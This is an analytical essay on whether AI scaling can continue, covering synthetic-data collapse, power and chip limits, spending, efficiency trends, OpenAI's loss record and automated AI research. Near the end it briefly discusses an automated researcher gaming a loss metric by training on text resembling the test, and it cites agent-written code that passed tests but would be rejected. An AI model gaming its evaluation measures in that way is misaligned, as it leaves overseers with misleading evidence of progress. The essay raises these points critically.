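A known danger of synthetic data is that each generation of models produces less varied text than the last. Suppose a rare word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 words of training text for its successor. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, neither the successor nor any later model in the line learns it. Unusual facts and turns of phrase disappear in the same way.

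Language models can deteriorate when they are trained on text from earlier models, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The models deteriorated much less when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data.

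Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024) that model collapse comes from discarding earlier data. In Shumailov's main experiment each generation's text replaced the previous one's, whereas companies can keep their human text and add to it. For linear regression, a method of fitting a line to data, they proved that the error grows steadily with each generation if new data replace old. If the new data are added instead, generation 2 makes up half of the collection, generation 3 a third, and so on, and the extra error from generation i is about 1/i² of the original error. The total error therefore never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

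The proof covers a very simple learner, and adding to the collection every time makes each training run more expensive. The proof also shows only that synthetic data need not ruin a model, which is much weaker than showing that it can replace new human text. But model collapse is not a hard limit on developers who have kept their old data.

Developers also rarely train on raw model output. Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) drew about 40% of its pretraining text from synthetic sources, much of it exercises and explanations based on human-written documents. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot had a model rewrite factual texts in different styles. A model trained once on each of ten rewritings answered about 29% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, compared with 24% for one trained ten times on the original. In mathematics and programming, software can discard synthetic solutions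 that fail a check, and the remaining solutions contain information that the model's own guesses did not. Patel attributes most of the improvement in public training collections to better filtering and better synthetic data.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of text "relatively smoothly" by training models on what agents experience in simulations and in the real world. That is plausible for software and mathematics, where results are easier to check. In fields where results are hard to check, a model's mistakes would go into the training data, so the shortage is likely to last longest there.

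### Electricity, chips and time

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical input would allow by the end of the decade. For comparison, it put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Input | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 50,000 |
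| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 80,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ | 1,000,000 |

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of updates. Latency is the delay as each update passes through every layer in order and chips exchange results. More chips can process more text per update, but beyond some point the extra text hardly improves the update. A run that has to finish within a few months therefore has a maximum size, whatever the budget. All four figures are very uncertain, and the one for data spans more than three orders of magnitude because nobody knew how useful images, video and synthetic text would be.

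Electricity sets the lowest limit on the size of training runs. An August 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. In September 2025 Epoch AI again concluded that growth could probably continue until 2030, provided companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

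Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run large models on small machines, argued the opposite in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). His argument has four steps:

1. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing computation.
2. Better chips used to provide that growth cheaply.
3. Chips have nearly stopped improving. Most of their time and energy goes into moving data, which physics makes more expensive the farther the data travel. Recent gains came from tricks that engineers can use only once, such as storing each number in 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
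4. Progress will therefore run out, in Dettmers's estimate after one or two more years of scaling.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He pointed out that well-documented training runs had used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical speed, so better software could get much more out of existing hardware. He added that the models of late 2025 came from older and smaller clusters than the ones companies were then building.

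Fu's reply implies a later limit but does not refute the third step, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The first step is weaker because it treats the computation needed for a given ability as fixed, when that amount has been falling quickly.

The demand for memory supports Dettmers's point that moving data is the bottleneck. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights and the stored keys and values of the earlier text, so AI systems need a lot of fast memory. The market researcher IDC said in a forecast that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). Manufacturers can build more factories, but that takes years.

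### How long spending can grow

Genewein and colleagues split the growth of "effective" computing power into three factors. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of roughly 11 times, which they round down to 10.

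Spending on chips cannot keep growing at its current rate. At this rate, a company that spent $50 billion on chips this year would be spending almost $5 trillion in five years, or about 4% of the world's present economic output. If spending levelled off, effective computing power would still increase about 4.5-fold a year. A funding collapse would slow that growth further, because companies would also have less to spend on the research that improves their methods.

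Revenue could pay for part of the growth. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed in two months. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but companies that spend more than they earn depend on investors who watch such figures.

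High costs can also keep a system from meeting an economic definition of AGI, because a system that can do a job but costs more than a human worker will not do most of the world's work. These costs are falling, however. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

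### Getting more from each operation

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a larger gain from better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), they placed many models and tests on one scale and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that takes 216 days to train on a given cluster would take 36 days after one year and one day after three. A millionfold gain, enough to halve the reducible error even at an exponent of 0.05, would take less than eight years with no new chips.

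In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and about 1/2,000 of the training run that Epoch AI thought electricity would allow by 2030. The ceilings in the table are real, but recent progress has stayed far below them.

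OpenAI's figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress and released the company's own record. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each value into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

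| Model | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further large changes | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under a scaling law, the yearly falls should instead get smaller if computation grows by the same factor every year, because the reducible error then shrinks by the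 same percentage each year.

Something other than steady growth in computation must therefore have changed. Better methods are one possibility. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more mundane one, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research on much larger clusters. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the break is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's curve had not been flat beforehand, which fits gw's account quite well.

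The measurement may also be unreliable, because the test text is a small amount of code from OpenAI's own projects. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from efficiency rather than larger runs. General measures of capability show no matching break in 2026, which is another reason to distinguish loss from ability.

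Even without OpenAI's record, the estimate by Ho and colleagues and Kaplan's statement seriously weaken arguments that scarce computing power will stop progress. Anyone making them also has to show that efficiency gains will end. The best reason to think they might is that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage would then slow progress by limiting both the size of models and the number of experiments.

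### Whether ideas get harder to find

Efficiency gains could also end because researchers run out of easy improvements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) documented this pattern across the economy. It treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their average productivity had therefore fallen to less than one eighteenth of its earlier level.

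If AI follows the same pattern, companies will need ever more research to keep up a sixfold yearly gain. AI systems might supply enough of it, depending on how much harder each gain is to find than the last and how much each gain raises the systems' research output. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.5 times as hard to find. If the doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, and their total output doubles, the next doubling takes 1.5/2, or 75%, of the time, and progress speeds up. If their output rises by only 20%, because they are waiting for experiments or working on the wrong problems, the next doubling takes 25% longer and progress slows down.

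The best outside evidence on how much AI already contributes to research comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Patel reports that METR found Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and probably owed most of this acceleration to using AI in research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

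The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series begun in 2024) that a change in training may explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused that. The same change in training may have reached Anthropic a year later. If so, AI systems doing research would explain much less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The two causes could also have worked together, and the public evidence does not separate their effects.

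Figures on how much the companies use AI do not establish how much it speeds up their research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing power spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but adds that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that under standard economic assumptions this implies that each researcher is more than twice as productive. That estimate depends on the quality of the code, and another METR note found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed all automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

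### Systems that might remove their own limits

Patel argues that narrow AI systems could lead to general ones. He thinks GPT-6 is still narrow, but that AI research is the kind of work narrow systems do well. Training methods also apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it can also predict text and generate images. A system that can't learn on the job might therefore discover a training method that lets its successors do so. Patel expects that automated research could produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

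The argument requires AI research to have a score that systems can try to improve. Patel's main candidate is loss on text the model has not seen. He discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them, and that his argument assumes this work is already done. Patel answers that several independent measures exist and that real breakthroughs improve results on many of them at once.

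Loss alone would be a bad guide to a model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could have an infinite loss if it never output the letter Z, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Conversely, an automated researcher could lower the loss by training on text that closely resembles the test, without making the model any better at other things. Fresh test text would detect this, but it would not show whether the model can learn a new job in a month, since the loss of a model with fixed weights does not measure that. Using several measures, as Patel suggests, makes gaming harder, but it works only for abilities that somebody has found a way to measure.

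In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gives a different reason for doubt. He says that a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgement is poor. If AI made 80% of the work 100 times as fast and left the other 20% unchanged, the work as a whole would be only about 4.8 times as fast. That would still be a large acceleration, but the new ideas may come from the remaining 20%. The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment, for instance, reached only 15% of the gain from a training method that people had invented, and Patel's forecast depends on that 15% rising quickly.
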